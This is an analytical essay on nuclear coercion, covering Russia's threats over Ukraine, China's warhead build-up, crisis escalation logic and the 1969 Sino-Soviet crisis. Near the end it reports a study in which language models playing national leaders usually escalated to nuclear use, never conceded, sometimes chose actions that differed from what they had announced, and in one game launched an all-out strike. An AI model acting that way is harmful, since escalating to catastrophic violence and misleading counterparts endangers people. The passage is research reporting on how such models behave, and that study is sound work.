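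The amount of threatening language is also a poor guide to the danger. Kyiv Post reports that an index of military and nuclear threats by the research group OpenMinds peaked in September 2024, 40 per cent above its previous high in October 2022. But American officials were most worried in October 2022. They were worried partly because of intercepted Russian military communications, and the details are still secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the one threat Perkovich considers serious was as serious as he thinks.

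### What did Russia get?

The results depended heavily on what Russia was asking for.

| What Russia wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| NATO forces stay out of the fighting | They stayed out |
| Western governments stop arming Ukraine | They sent more arms, often late and in small steps |
| Ukraine does not fire Western long-range missiles into Russia | The United States refused permission until November 2024, then gave it |
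| Ukraine stops attacking land Russia has annexed | Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson six weeks after the annexation |
| Ukraine surrenders | Ukraine fought on, and invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 |

In *Russia's catch-all nuclear rhetoric in its war against Ukraine*, Horovitz and Arndt (2022) had already found much of this pattern in the war's first seven months. They judged that Russia had deterred foreign military intervention but mostly failed to discourage aid and sanctions. Its nuclear pressure on Ukraine had provoked Western warnings.

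NATO's decision to stay out of the fighting is good evidence that Russia's nuclear weapons deterred it, but weaker evidence that Putin's threats did. In October 2021, before the invasion, Biden had already listed avoiding a war with Russia among his priorities. He later refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine because NATO and Russian pilots might have fought each other. He would probably have made the same choice even if Putin had never mentioned nuclear weapons, since he knew Russia had thousands of them. The United States also had no treaty obligation to fight for Ukraine, which was not a NATO member.

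Even so, Russia's nuclear arsenal clearly helped it to attack Ukraine without having to fight Ukraine's supporters. Horovitz and Wachs (2022), in *Russia's nuclear threats in the war against Ukraine*, warned that if Russia could use nuclear deterrence to shield a conventional invasion in this way, it might further destabilise Europe.

Zelensky offered a ceasefire that would leave Russia holding much of the land it has taken, and called it a "very big compromise". But he made the offer after more than four years of conventional war, and explained it by saying that Putin did not want to leave Ukrainian land. That would be a reason to compromise even if Russia had no nuclear weapons.

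### Does delay count as success?

Stein calls the American approach "learning by doing". The United States sent a new kind of weapon, waited to see how Russia reacted, and then sent a more powerful one. It began with shoulder-fired anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, then sent rocket artillery, and later armoured vehicles and air defences. In January 2023 the United States, Britain and Germany agreed to send tanks. In May 2023 Britain sent missiles that could reach Crimea, and the United States approved training for Ukrainian pilots on F-16 fighters. Russia complained about each step but did not attack any NATO country.

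Stein concludes that Russian threats did not stop the United States from expanding its aid but did limit how much it sent and how quickly. Solodkyy (2024), in *The Failure of ‘Escalation Management’*, argues that Western fear of escalation made the war longer and worse. Threats that delay a weapon without stopping its delivery can still benefit Russia significantly, because a weapon can lose much of its value by arriving late. If Ukraine asks for missiles that can hit Russian ammunition depots and receives them a year later, Russia may have spent the year moving the depots out of range.

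But the weapons might have come late anyway, because Western armies had limited stocks, Ukrainian crews needed training, and governments argued about the cost. Nobody knows how much faster the aid would have come if Putin had said nothing. Russia failed by the strict standard Sechser and Fuhrmann applied to compellent threats, because it did not get what it demanded. It seems fairer to say that fear of nuclear war delayed the aid somewhat, and that Putin's threats caused an unknown share of that delay.

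The gradual approach may also have made each threat less effective than the last, because Western leaders saw that nothing happened when they ignored earlier ones. nra.lv's *Krievijas kodolšantāža* (2026), a Latvian commentary, argues that the threats have become predictable and no longer work. Stein warns that a government that has safely taken ten small steps may become too confident about the eleventh, even though nobody knows exactly where Russia's real limit is. Ten safe steps are good evidence of how Russia responds to deliveries of tanks and missiles, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to an attempt to retake Crimea.

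### What did each theory expect?

The war is a poor test of whether superiority matters between the United States and Russia, because neither had a large nuclear advantage over the other. Kofman reports that in September 2022 the United States had 659 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and Russia had 540, but both could deploy roughly the 1,550 strategic warheads that New START allowed. Either could destroy the other after absorbing an attack. Kroenig's theory therefore implies that they had similar losses to fear and that other differences should have decided the outcome.

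A supporter of Kroenig could point out that Russia has a large advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which American officials estimate it has between 1,000 and 2,000. These might have helped Russia in a nuclear war confined to Europe, but they would not have protected Russian cities if the war had spread. They also did not stop aid to Ukraine. This is weak evidence against the value of such an advantage, since the aid might have come faster without it.

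The nuclear revolution theory did not clearly predict whether Russia's threats would stop aid to Ukraine. Under the theory, Russia's higher stakes should have helped it, and Stein notes that Russian leaders felt Ukraine mattered much more to them than to the United States. But Russia was also trying to change the status quo by force, which should have counted against it.

The theory does better if one considers the stakes of each demand separately. Suppose that Russia values nuclear war at −1,000 in the formula for resolve. Stopping one delivery of tanks might be worth 2.5 to Russia and failing to stop it −2.5, which gives an R of about 0.5 per cent. Keeping NATO's air forces from destroying its army might be worth 100 and failing to do so −100, which gives an R of about 18 per cent. Biden could therefore reasonably expect Russia to tolerate the tanks but not the air attacks. He would also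 run less risk himself by sending tanks, which is much less likely to start a nuclear war than shooting down Russian pilots.

This explanation fits the results well, but the stakes are easy to work out once we know who gave way. The explanation also does not distinguish between the theories, because Kroenig agrees that stakes affect resolve.

Ukraine's own behaviour is harder for both theories to explain. Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons and Ukraine had none, so both theories imply that Russia's arsenal should have given it an advantage. Yet Ukraine refused to surrender, recaptured land that Putin had promised to defend with every weapon, and destroyed some of the bombers that could have carried nuclear weapons. This matches the low success rate that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for nuclear-armed states that threatened non-nuclear ones.

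Kroenig's model can explain Ukraine's refusal if Ukrainian leaders thought that losing their country would be nearly as bad as a nuclear attack. Their R would then be close to 100 per cent, and no Russian advantage could make them give in. Ukraine may also have doubted that Russia would carry out the threat. Even overwhelming superiority can therefore fail against a state fighting for survival, but we can infer little from this case about how a state would behave in a smaller dispute.

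Russia's threats may have influenced Ukraine more through its weapons suppliers than directly. In 2023 Ukraine's defence minister again confirmed an agreement not to fire long-range Western weapons into Russia. Ukraine had accepted this limit to keep receiving weapons from American and European governments, which wanted it partly because they feared a wider war. Russia could thus restrain Ukraine somewhat by using its arsenal to frighten other countries, even when Ukrainians were not frightened enough to obey.

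### Why did Russia not use nuclear weapons?

American resolve may be one reason Putin has not launched a nuclear strike. Biden warned that nuclear use "on any scale" would have severe consequences, but his officials never hinted at a nuclear response. If Putin believed the warning, he probably feared that NATO would attack his forces with conventional weapons. Russia's army was already struggling against Ukraine, and Stein thinks Russian commanders knew that NATO's conventional forces were stronger than theirs. But a weaker army also gives a government more reason to use nuclear weapons, as NATO planned to do during the Cold War. So NATO's strength could have discouraged a nuclear strike only if Putin thought he could avoid fighting NATO by not launching one.

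Pressure from China and India may also have mattered. Russia needed both as trading partners, and Perkovich notes that Putin and other officials several times mentioned international condemnation as a reason Russia was not making nuclear threats. These statements are direct evidence, but they were also a convenient way for Putin to look responsible. The G20 declaration cannot explain his denial of 27 October 2022, which came almost three weeks earlier, but China and India may have warned him privately before he made it.

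A nuclear strike might also have done Russia little good. Ukrainian troops were spread along a long front, so destroying a few units might not have stopped an advance. Fallout could have harmed Russian soldiers and land that Russia claimed. Stein quotes the scholar Dima Adamsky as finding that Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons have "no meaningfully defined mission". If Russian planners had no clear idea of what a strike would achieve, even a mild fear of the consequences could have deterred them.

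These explanations are compatible, and no public record of Putin's deliberations shows which mattered most. He may also never have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American estimate of up to 50 per cent applied only if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt. Russia instead called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, withdrew its troops from Kherson across the Dnipro river and held a new line. Stein wrote in 2023 that the American strategy would face its hardest test if Russia were about to suffer a strategic defeat, and Russia had not reached that point by December 2026.

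## Why did China give up its small arsenal?

The United States and Russia have had roughly equal strategic nuclear forces during the war in Ukraine. For decades, China chose to have far fewer weapons than either, so it followed the advice of nuclear revolution theorists more closely than the superpowers ever did. It is now expanding its arsenal quickly. If its leaders only want to be sure that they can retaliate, they are still following that advice. If they expect a larger arsenal to win them concessions, they agree at least partly with Kroenig.

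### How the small arsenal worked

China's first leaders thought a few bombs would be enough. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Zhou Enlai as saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

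After border clashes in 1969, China treated the Soviet Union as its main enemy. In the 1980s its leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped enlarging the force and making nuclear material for bombs. They had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was by then nearly an ally. As late as 2019 China had only about 290 warheads, most of them for missiles that could not reach the American mainland.

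A small force deters an attacker that can't be sure of destroying all of it. Suppose China has 20 missiles that can reach American cities, and an American attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is only about 12 per cent. But if better sensors and more accurate weapons raise the chance for each missile to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82 per cent. If China then expands its force to 300 missiles, the chance of destroying every one falls to about 5 per cent.

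This calculation assumes that the missiles survive or fail independently. If the United States learned to track mobile launchers, it could find many of them at once, so building more launchers of the same type would help China much less.

### How large is the expansion?

The US Defense Department's annual reports to Congress show how quickly its estimates rose:

| Year of report | Estimated Chinese warheads |
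|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s |
| 2022 | More than 400 |
| 2023 | More than 500 |
| 2024 | More than 600 |
| 2025 | Low 600s |

In its latest report, from December 2025, the Defense Department found that China had slowed its production of warheads but still expected the country to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, independently estimate that China has about 620. They point out that American projections have been wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. More recently the Defense Department projected 1,500 by 2035, but has left that figure out of its last three reports.

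In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found that China was building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. China is also building about 30 silos elsewhere for an older type of missile. The Defense Department says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no widespread loading in commercial images. Their estimate of China's total exceeds 600 warheads only because they assign up to 160 to the new silos, so even the current total is uncertain.

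China also seems to be preparing to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive. Erickson (2025) summarises the Defense Department's evidence, which includes a system that can detect a long-range missile in 90 seconds and raise an alert in three or four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Launching on warning would protect missiles in silos, which can't move, but it would give Chinese leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

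Kristensen and colleagues think China still stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, so most of the force could not launch at short notice in peacetime. They add that the United States and Russia have long been able to launch on warning, and that China could do the same without giving up its promise not to strike first.

### Did China fear that it could not retaliate?

The simplest explanation is that American weapons had made the small arsenal vulnerable. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan 2023), a study of Chinese-language debates, found that strategists increasingly believed American non-nuclear weapons threatened China's nuclear forces. It found limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy, and argues that China was changing its forces so that it could still carry out its existing strategy.

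Zhang argues that China expanded its arsenal when it did because its leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and a force built to hit Soviet cities was of little use against it. They set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that American weapons were the main reason for China's build-up. American missile defences had improved gradually, and China had not greatly enlarged its arsenal after President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Zhao also argues that decoys and manoeuvring missiles would get past defences more cheaply than hundreds of silos. When foreigners found the silos, Chinese officials did not blame American weapons, and state media said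 the silos were windmills.

Zhang's account answers the point about 1983, when the United States was not an enemy, but it is less convincing about 2002. The objection to silos is weaker because Zhao accepts that they help against a disarming attack. Bowen (2026) explains in *Restrain and Hedge* that the United States would want to aim two warheads at each silo in case one failed. China's 350 new silos could therefore absorb 700 of the roughly 1,600 deployed US warheads. The denials are also weak evidence, since Zhao himself thinks Beijing used them to deflect foreign pressure and buy time.

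China therefore probably expanded its arsenal in large part because it feared losing its ability to retaliate after a first strike. This fits the theory of the nuclear revolution well, but it fits Jervis's version better than Waltz's, because China's leaders seem to have decided that a small chance of retaliation was no longer enough to deter an attack.

### Would a larger arsenal help in a war over Taiwan?

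China claims Taiwan, and the United States might defend the island if China invaded. Fravel and colleagues found that as China's conventional forces grew stronger in the region, Chinese strategists became more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons to avoid losing. American work on low-yield weapons added to this fear.

If the United States used one small nuclear weapon against a Chinese fleet, a threat to destroy American cities in response might not be believable. Zhao thinks the Chinese military therefore wants weapons it could use in a similarly limited way. The Defense Department's 2025 report supports this view, saying China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. But Zhao points out that intercontinental missiles have no direct role in a limited exchange near Taiwan, so this motive can't explain 320 desert silos.

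The silos might still help indirectly by making escalation more dangerous for the United States. Suppose an American president values winning a dispute over Taiwan at 10 and submitting at −10. If few Chinese missiles could reach the United States, the president might value nuclear war at −100, so R would be about 18 per cent. If the expansion lowers that value to −1,000, R falls to about 2 per cent. The president would then be much less willing to risk even a limited nuclear strike.

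Both theories predict this fall in leverage, Kroenig's because the United States has lost much of its superiority and Jervis's because the two countries have become mutually vulnerable. A wish to deny Washington leverage over Taiwan is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the theories, but it does suggest that Chinese leaders believed the United States had some leverage to lose. Zhao cites Li Bin, a leading Chinese nuclear expert, who has long argued that Washington could become more aggressive if it believed it had superiority.

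China might also use a secure arsenal to deter other countries from intervening against an invasion, much as Russia's arsenal helped it attack Ukraine without having to fight NATO. Zhao reports that many Chinese experts think Putin's nuclear signals effectively limited Western military aid. He thinks China might also make bold nuclear signals in a war over Taiwan, but is unlikely to use nuclear weapons first. This is evidence about how China might use its new arsenal, but not about why it began to build one, since it started building the silos before Russia invaded Ukraine.

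### Do Chinese leaders want respect?

Zhao's own explanation is mainly political. He argues that Xi Jinping, who came to power in 2012, expected the United States to resist China's rise and thought visible strength would make Washington more accommodating. Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status. In December 2012 he told the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used about it. He made the force a full military service in 2015, and in March 2021, as relations with the United States worsened, he ordered faster work on "high-level strategic deterrent" systems.

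If Xi thinks this way, he resembles the American officials of the 1970s who worried about how the nuclear balance looked to other governments. But he seems to expect more from looking strong than they did. Zhao says Chinese leaders hope a larger arsenal will discourage the United States from restricting China's economy or undermining its political system. Neither theory explains how a larger arsenal could do that, since neither country would plausibly risk nuclear war over export controls. Zhao notes that nuclear weapons did not protect the Soviet Union from economic and political pressure.

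The evidence for this motive comes largely from speeches, military writings and a professor's account of what Xi told missile officers in private, and a leader has an obvious reason to praise missiles when addressing a missile force. Earlier leaders also believed that nuclear weapons brought status. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without them China would not have been called a major power, but the arsenal stayed small. This belief alone can't explain the expansion unless something else changed. Zhao argues that Xi saw a growing threat from the United States, which makes his explanation closer to Zhang's than it first appears.

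Chinese ideas about stability also make the two explanations hard to separate. Logan's *Chinese Views of Strategic Stability* finds that Chinese writers think stability rests on mutual vulnerability, the general state of U.S.-China relations, the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and beliefs about whether anyone could control a nuclear war. They think all four are getting weaker, partly because of American actions. A strategist who holds this view could support more missiles both to survive an attack and to make Washington treat China as an equal.

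### Did the armed forces push for it?

Mao and Deng deliberately restrained the military's nuclear ambitions. Under Xi, according to Zhao, officers and arms manufacturers have had more freedom to ask for weapons, and civilian experts have had less chance to object. Some senior experts doubted that China should invest so heavily in silos, but the military won the argument and the doubters went quiet. Many other experts learned of the silos only when foreigners found them. Officials also have an incentive to do more than they think Xi wants, because he demands loyalty and often gives only general instructions.

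This helps to explain the speed of the work and perhaps its poor quality. American intelligence found that some silo lids did not work properly, possibly because of corruption, haste or both. It explains less convincingly why the expansion began, since Xi had called for a stronger missile force before the new silo fields existed. In July 2023 he replaced the force's two most senior officers with men from the navy and air force, and commanders he could remove so easily probably did not force the build-up on him.

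### Is China seeking parity?

If China only wants to be able to retaliate, it should stop expanding once enough of its weapons would survive an attack. If its leaders think the nuclear balance itself brings leverage, they should keep building until they match the United States, and perhaps beyond. But the number needed for retaliation rises whenever the United States improves its defences or its ability to find Chinese missiles. Observers therefore can't tell which goal China's thousandth warhead would serve without knowing what Chinese planners expect the United States to build.

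American writers disagree about whether China is approaching parity. Kroenig and Rosenstein, in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, cite an official American projection that China will match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the present expansion will lead to parity, because even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the American stockpile. Much of this disagreement is about which warheads to count. The United States keeps more than half of its stockpile in storage, so if China deployed all 1,500 warheads, it would nearly match the number the United States deploys.

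Chinese statements give little support to the idea that China seeks parity. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), Chinese authors describe relations with the United States as "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the two arsenals are unequal but neither side can prevent retaliation. Zhao quotes Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's college, who wrote that China could make a strong enemy hesitate without "numerical and quantitative equivalence". Jervis could have accepted both statements. But Zhao thinks China may be deciding step by step how far to expand, so its leaders' stated aims from a few years ago are only a rough guide to where they will stop.

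### Should the United States build up too?

New START never covered China. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Russia offered to keep to its limits without inspections. The United States declined, according to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*. China refused to join new talks, saying the two countries with the largest arsenals had the main responsibility for arms control.

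Kroenig and Rosenstein had already recommended putting more warheads on existing American missiles as soon as the treaty expired. They think China will use its arsenal to coerce the United States as well as to deter it. They also want the United States to keep aiming at its rivals' nuclear forces, partly to limit the damage if a war began. They leave the number of extra warheads to officials with access to classified information.

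In *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*, Amato (2026) suggests deploying about 2,400 warheads in total. He argues that the United States might have to fight one nuclear rival while deterring two others, and that it would probably lose some of its bombers in the conventional fighting. He does not think it must match Russia and China combined. His argument for keeping weapons in reserve does not depend on superiority winning crises, so someone who rejects Kroenig's theory could accept it, though they might think a smaller reserve was enough.

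Bowen recommends restraint. With 2,400 warheads, the United States could aim 700 at China's new silos and still have 1,700 for everything else. But it would struggle to find mobile missiles, and several Chinese warheads might hit American cities even after a successful attack. He doubts that a president facing such losses would be any more willing to escalate on behalf of an ally. He also expects Russia and China to respond with more weapons, and thinks the United States would have a much harder time outbuilding China than it had outbuilding the Soviet Union.

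He therefore wants the United States to emphasize damage limitation less, seek an agreement with both rivals, and invest in factories in case they refuse. This advice is most persuasive if China is expanding its arsenal because it fears an American attack, as Zhang believes, along with Fravel and colleagues. If Xi mainly wants status, American restraint may do less to slow the expansion.

Bowen's hedge would also take years. The United States planned to make 80 plutonium warhead cores a year by 2030, but one of its two production sites will probably not start work until 2035. It could respond faster by loading warheads it already has in storage onto existing missiles, submarines and bombers, which CSIS estimates could significantly enlarge its deployed force within a year. This makes it less risky for the United States to wait and see what China does, provided that it has enough warning of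 a crisis. Kroenig and Rosenstein say that loading the warheads could take anywhere from weeks to years, partly because few cranes are certified to lift nuclear weapons.

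## Does a state facing a disarming advantage yield or escalate?

China has had years to build missiles and silos that would make an American disarming attack harder, but a government that learns during a crisis that its rival may be able to disarm it has only days or hours to respond. Kroenig's theory implies that such a government will usually give way, because it would lose far more in a war than its rival would. But it can also change how it deploys and controls its nuclear weapons, and many of those changes make nuclear war more likely.

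### What can the weaker state do?

Conceding immediately reduces the danger to both sides, and it makes sense when the weaker state cares more about avoiding war than about the dispute. But the stronger state could still disarm it afterward, so a government that expects further demands may refuse even a small one.

The weaker state, B, can also disperse and hide its weapons. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles had about an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. If B hides its 20 missiles well enough to cut the chance of destroying each one to 80 per cent, the stronger state, A, has only about a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all. This is a good option for B if it has hiding places and enough time. The danger for A is greatest while the missiles are moving, because it may mistake the movement for preparations to attack.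 It may also decide to strike before its advantage disappears.

It makes sense for B to delegate launch authority if it fears for its leaders' survival. A then gains less by striking B's capital, but the risk of an unauthorised launch grows with each officer given that authority. If 12 officers each have a 0.2 per cent chance of firing without good reason during the crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 2.4 per cent.

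Launch on warning suits a state that can't hide its missiles but whose sensors would detect an attack in time to launch them. It removes A's disarming advantage but makes A's safety depend on B's warning system. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a false alarm that B's leaders believe, the chance of at least one in a month is about 3 per cent.

This can also weaken A's bargaining position. In the earlier example, a state that could prevent 90 per cent of the damage from a nuclear war would accept an 18 per cent risk of one, while a state that could prevent none would accept only 2 per cent. If B would launch its missiles before A could destroy them, A would also accept only a 2 per cent risk, so a month-long crisis would be too dangerous for it.

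B can also threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, which makes most sense if it expects to lose the conventional fighting. According to the Belfer Center's *Utility Nuclear Weapons and Strategy No First Use*, nuclear-armed states that fear being outmatched tend to reject promises of no first use. Pakistan made such a threat during the Kargil War of 1999, when its foreign secretary warned that it would not hesitate to use any weapon it had. When India's army chief suggested opening a second front, the prime minister was reportedly shocked and reminded him that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. If this account is accurate, Pakistan's arsenal helped restrain its stronger opponent, but Pakistan still lost the ground it had seized.

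Some American analysts have opposed planning for disarming attacks because of how the targeted states might respond. The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) argued that if Russia and China thought such attacks were feasible, they would adopt countermeasures that left the United States less secure.

### Is it better to use nuclear weapons than to lose them?

B's last option is to attack first. According to the use-or-lose argument, a government that expects an enemy to destroy its nuclear weapons should fire them while it still can. The argument is strongest if war is certain, but it leaves out the enemy's retaliation.

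Suppose B values suffering a nuclear attack at −1,000 and conceding peacefully at −10. By attacking first it could destroy a few of A's weapons and reduce its own losses slightly, to −950. If p is the probability that A will attack while B waits, B should attack first only if

−950 ≥ p(−1,000) + (1 − p)(−10)

B would therefore have to be about 95 per cent sure that A was going to attack. If striking first would halve B's losses, the threshold would fall to just under 50 per cent. But a state weak enough for its rival to disarm can rarely destroy half of that rival's arsenal, so the 95 per cent threshold is more realistic.

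In some cases B should not attack first even if it is certain that A will attack. A's disarming attack would aim at B's missile bases and might spare most of B's cities. If B attacked A's cities, A would probably retaliate against B's. If B values the disarming attack at −400 and the retaliation at −1,000, it is better off losing its weapons than using them.

B's leaders face more pressure to strike if they expect A to overthrow and kill them, since they may then care little about what happens to their country. They might also fire one or two nuclear weapons at an invading army to try to frighten A into stopping.

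A's behaviour affects p. To get B to concede, A has to convince B that it will attack if B refuses and won't attack if B agrees. It is hard to convince B of the second when A could break its promise within minutes. And if B doubts the promise and gets ready to launch, A may conclude that B is about to attack and strike first.

### In which crises should superiority help?

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald classify nuclear crises by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. A large imbalance between arsenals strengthens that incentive for both sides. Leaders have more control if officers can't fire without orders, each side knows what would provoke the other, fighting stays away from nuclear forces, and the two governments can talk.

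| Type of crisis | Incentive for first use | Control | Does superiority help? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Good | No | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Good | Sometimes, near the nuclear threshold | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Poor | Only if it affects resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Poor | Yes | A future US-North Korean crisis |

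By this account, superiority should help most in a firestorm crisis, which is also the most dangerous type because a nuclear attack could come after little fighting. Bell and Macdonald expect governments to enter such crises only over vital interests, so the state with the advantage may rarely get to use it.

A disarming advantage gives both sides a stronger incentive to strike first, so it moves a crisis towards the staircase or firestorm type. The weaker state's response can then determine which. If it keeps firm control of its weapons, leaders may still be able to manage the escalation, as in a staircase crisis, but if it delegates authority to use them to dozens of officers, leaders may not be able to, as in a firestorm crisis.

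The classification helps explain why studies that combine all nuclear crises get inconsistent results. It is less useful for deciding between the two main theories. Kroenig argues that superiority affects resolve, so he could accept the entry for brinkmanship crises without giving up his theory. The firestorm example is a crisis that has not happened, so the claim that superiority helps in such crises rests mostly on reasoning.

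### What did China do in 1969?

The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is probably the closest historical case. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) cites a CIA estimate that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, few enough for a capable enemy to destroy in a first strike.

China and the Soviet Union both claimed small, uninhabited islands in the Ussuri River. On the night of 1 March about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao Island, and the next morning they ambushed Soviet border guards. Mao seems to have intended a limited warning, because the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the year before had alarmed him. Gerson finds little sign that he considered the nuclear balance. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression, and on 15 March their forces probably started a second, much larger battle on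 the island.

The Soviet Union then combined offers of talks with nuclear hints. Moscow radio announced in Mandarin that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads and that China had no such rockets. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Zhou Enlai thought the Soviets were bluffing. In May China offered to talk, but only if Moscow first admitted that the old border treaties were unequal, which Moscow had refused to do in 1964.

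Soviet pressure increased over the summer:

- In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear sites.
- On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, in western China.
- On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.
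- On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about such an attack.

Gerson thinks this last report did the most to convince Chinese leaders that the danger was real. They immediately ordered preparations for war, including air-raid shelters and plans to evacuate cities. They had little faith in their few nuclear weapons, so they tried to deter an attack by threatening a long conventional war. On 11 September Zhou met Kosygin at Beijing airport and told him that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would "fight to the bitter end".

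China soon agreed to formal border talks, but its leaders became more frightened. Before the airport meeting they had suspected that Kosygin's plane might be carrying commandos. After it, they expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day, and put obstacles on Beijing's runways. When nothing happened, Mao and the defence minister, Lin Biao, began to worry that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou. On 18 October Lin ordered China's nuclear forces to prepare to launch, though only Mao could approve firing a missile. It is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. The talks opened two days later.

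China therefore yielded and prepared for war at the same time. Like Downes and Glaser, Gerson counts China's agreement to talk as a rare success for nuclear compellence. But the Soviet Union gained very little. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the two sides did not reach a conclusive settlement for more than a decade. The danger of a conventional attack may also have influenced China, since the August ambush took place in a region Chinese officials considered especially vulnerable.

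The Soviet threats also endangered the Soviet Union. China sent the alert order only to the headquarters of its missile force, so Lin probably did not intend it as a signal. If Soviet intelligence had detected the preparations, Moscow might have concluded that China was about to attack.

Chinese leaders thought an attack was imminent three times in about six weeks, and they never used their nuclear weapons. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the use-or-lose argument. But China had an unusual alternative to striking first, because its leaders believed its huge population and army could go on fighting after a nuclear attack. A smaller country might have felt more pressure to strike. We also don't know how certain Mao was each time, and by the calculation above, he would have needed to be almost completely sure an attack was coming to justify striking first.

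Historians disagree about whether Moscow was bluffing. Gerson found no evidence that it ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, while the Hoover Institution holds that it did. A Soviet defector recalled that the defence minister wanted to use enormous bombs against China and that another senior officer warned this would mean world war. In September 1969 the US State Department put the chance of a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites at well under 50 per cent, but Kissinger was more worried. This uncertainty matters less for judging China's behaviour, because its leaders acted on what they believed.

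### What has North Korea done since 2017?

North Korea has faced an even larger imbalance. In 2017 it tested its most powerful bomb and its first intercontinental missiles, and President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". The next year it suspended both kinds of test, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump. But it kept its weapons and resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022.

In September 2022 North Korea also adopted a law that allows it to use nuclear weapons if it judges an attack is imminent. Under the law, a nuclear strike should follow automatically if an enemy attack endangers its command system. North Korea has thus combined a temporary concession with a threat of early use and something close to delegation of launch authority. The threat may be partly a bluff, because outsiders can't tell whether its officers could really fire without Kim. Even so, the United States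 would now take a greater risk if it tried to kill him at the start of a war.

North Korea's behaviour is weak evidence that superiority produces lasting concessions. Trump's threats may have contributed to the pause in testing, but so may economic sanctions and the prospect of a summit. Partial American missile defences could also make matters worse, as in Powell's model.

### What happens in simulations?

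Real cases are rare, so researchers also simulate nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a larger army. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

On each turn, both models announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

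In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often the models used a nuclear weapon, because it also counts threats against cities, which his scale ranks above limited strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side reached the tactical nuclear level, the other backed down only 18 per cent of the time according to the main text, or 14 per cent according to the appendix.

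Nuclear superiority did not reliably help models win Payne's games. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces in the four games without a deadline but lost all of them to models that had learned to expect restraint from it. In games with a deadline, it used much more force and won six out of eight.

One scenario came close to testing use-or-lose pressure. Each player was told that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that whichever side hesitated faced "total annihilation". In one game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by pulling its forces back because it judged that the intelligence might be wrong.

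These results are weak evidence about human leaders. Twenty-one games are too few for precise rates, and the rules encouraged escalation by giving territory to whichever side took the more extreme action. A model could destroy the enemy's capital and win without fearing death or the loss of family. In the first-strike scenario, players were also told that attacking first would probably save them. Real leaders would have to judge that for themselves, and it would often be false.

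Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers first compare the models with people. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive.

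## How could AI create a disarming advantage, and who would believe in it?

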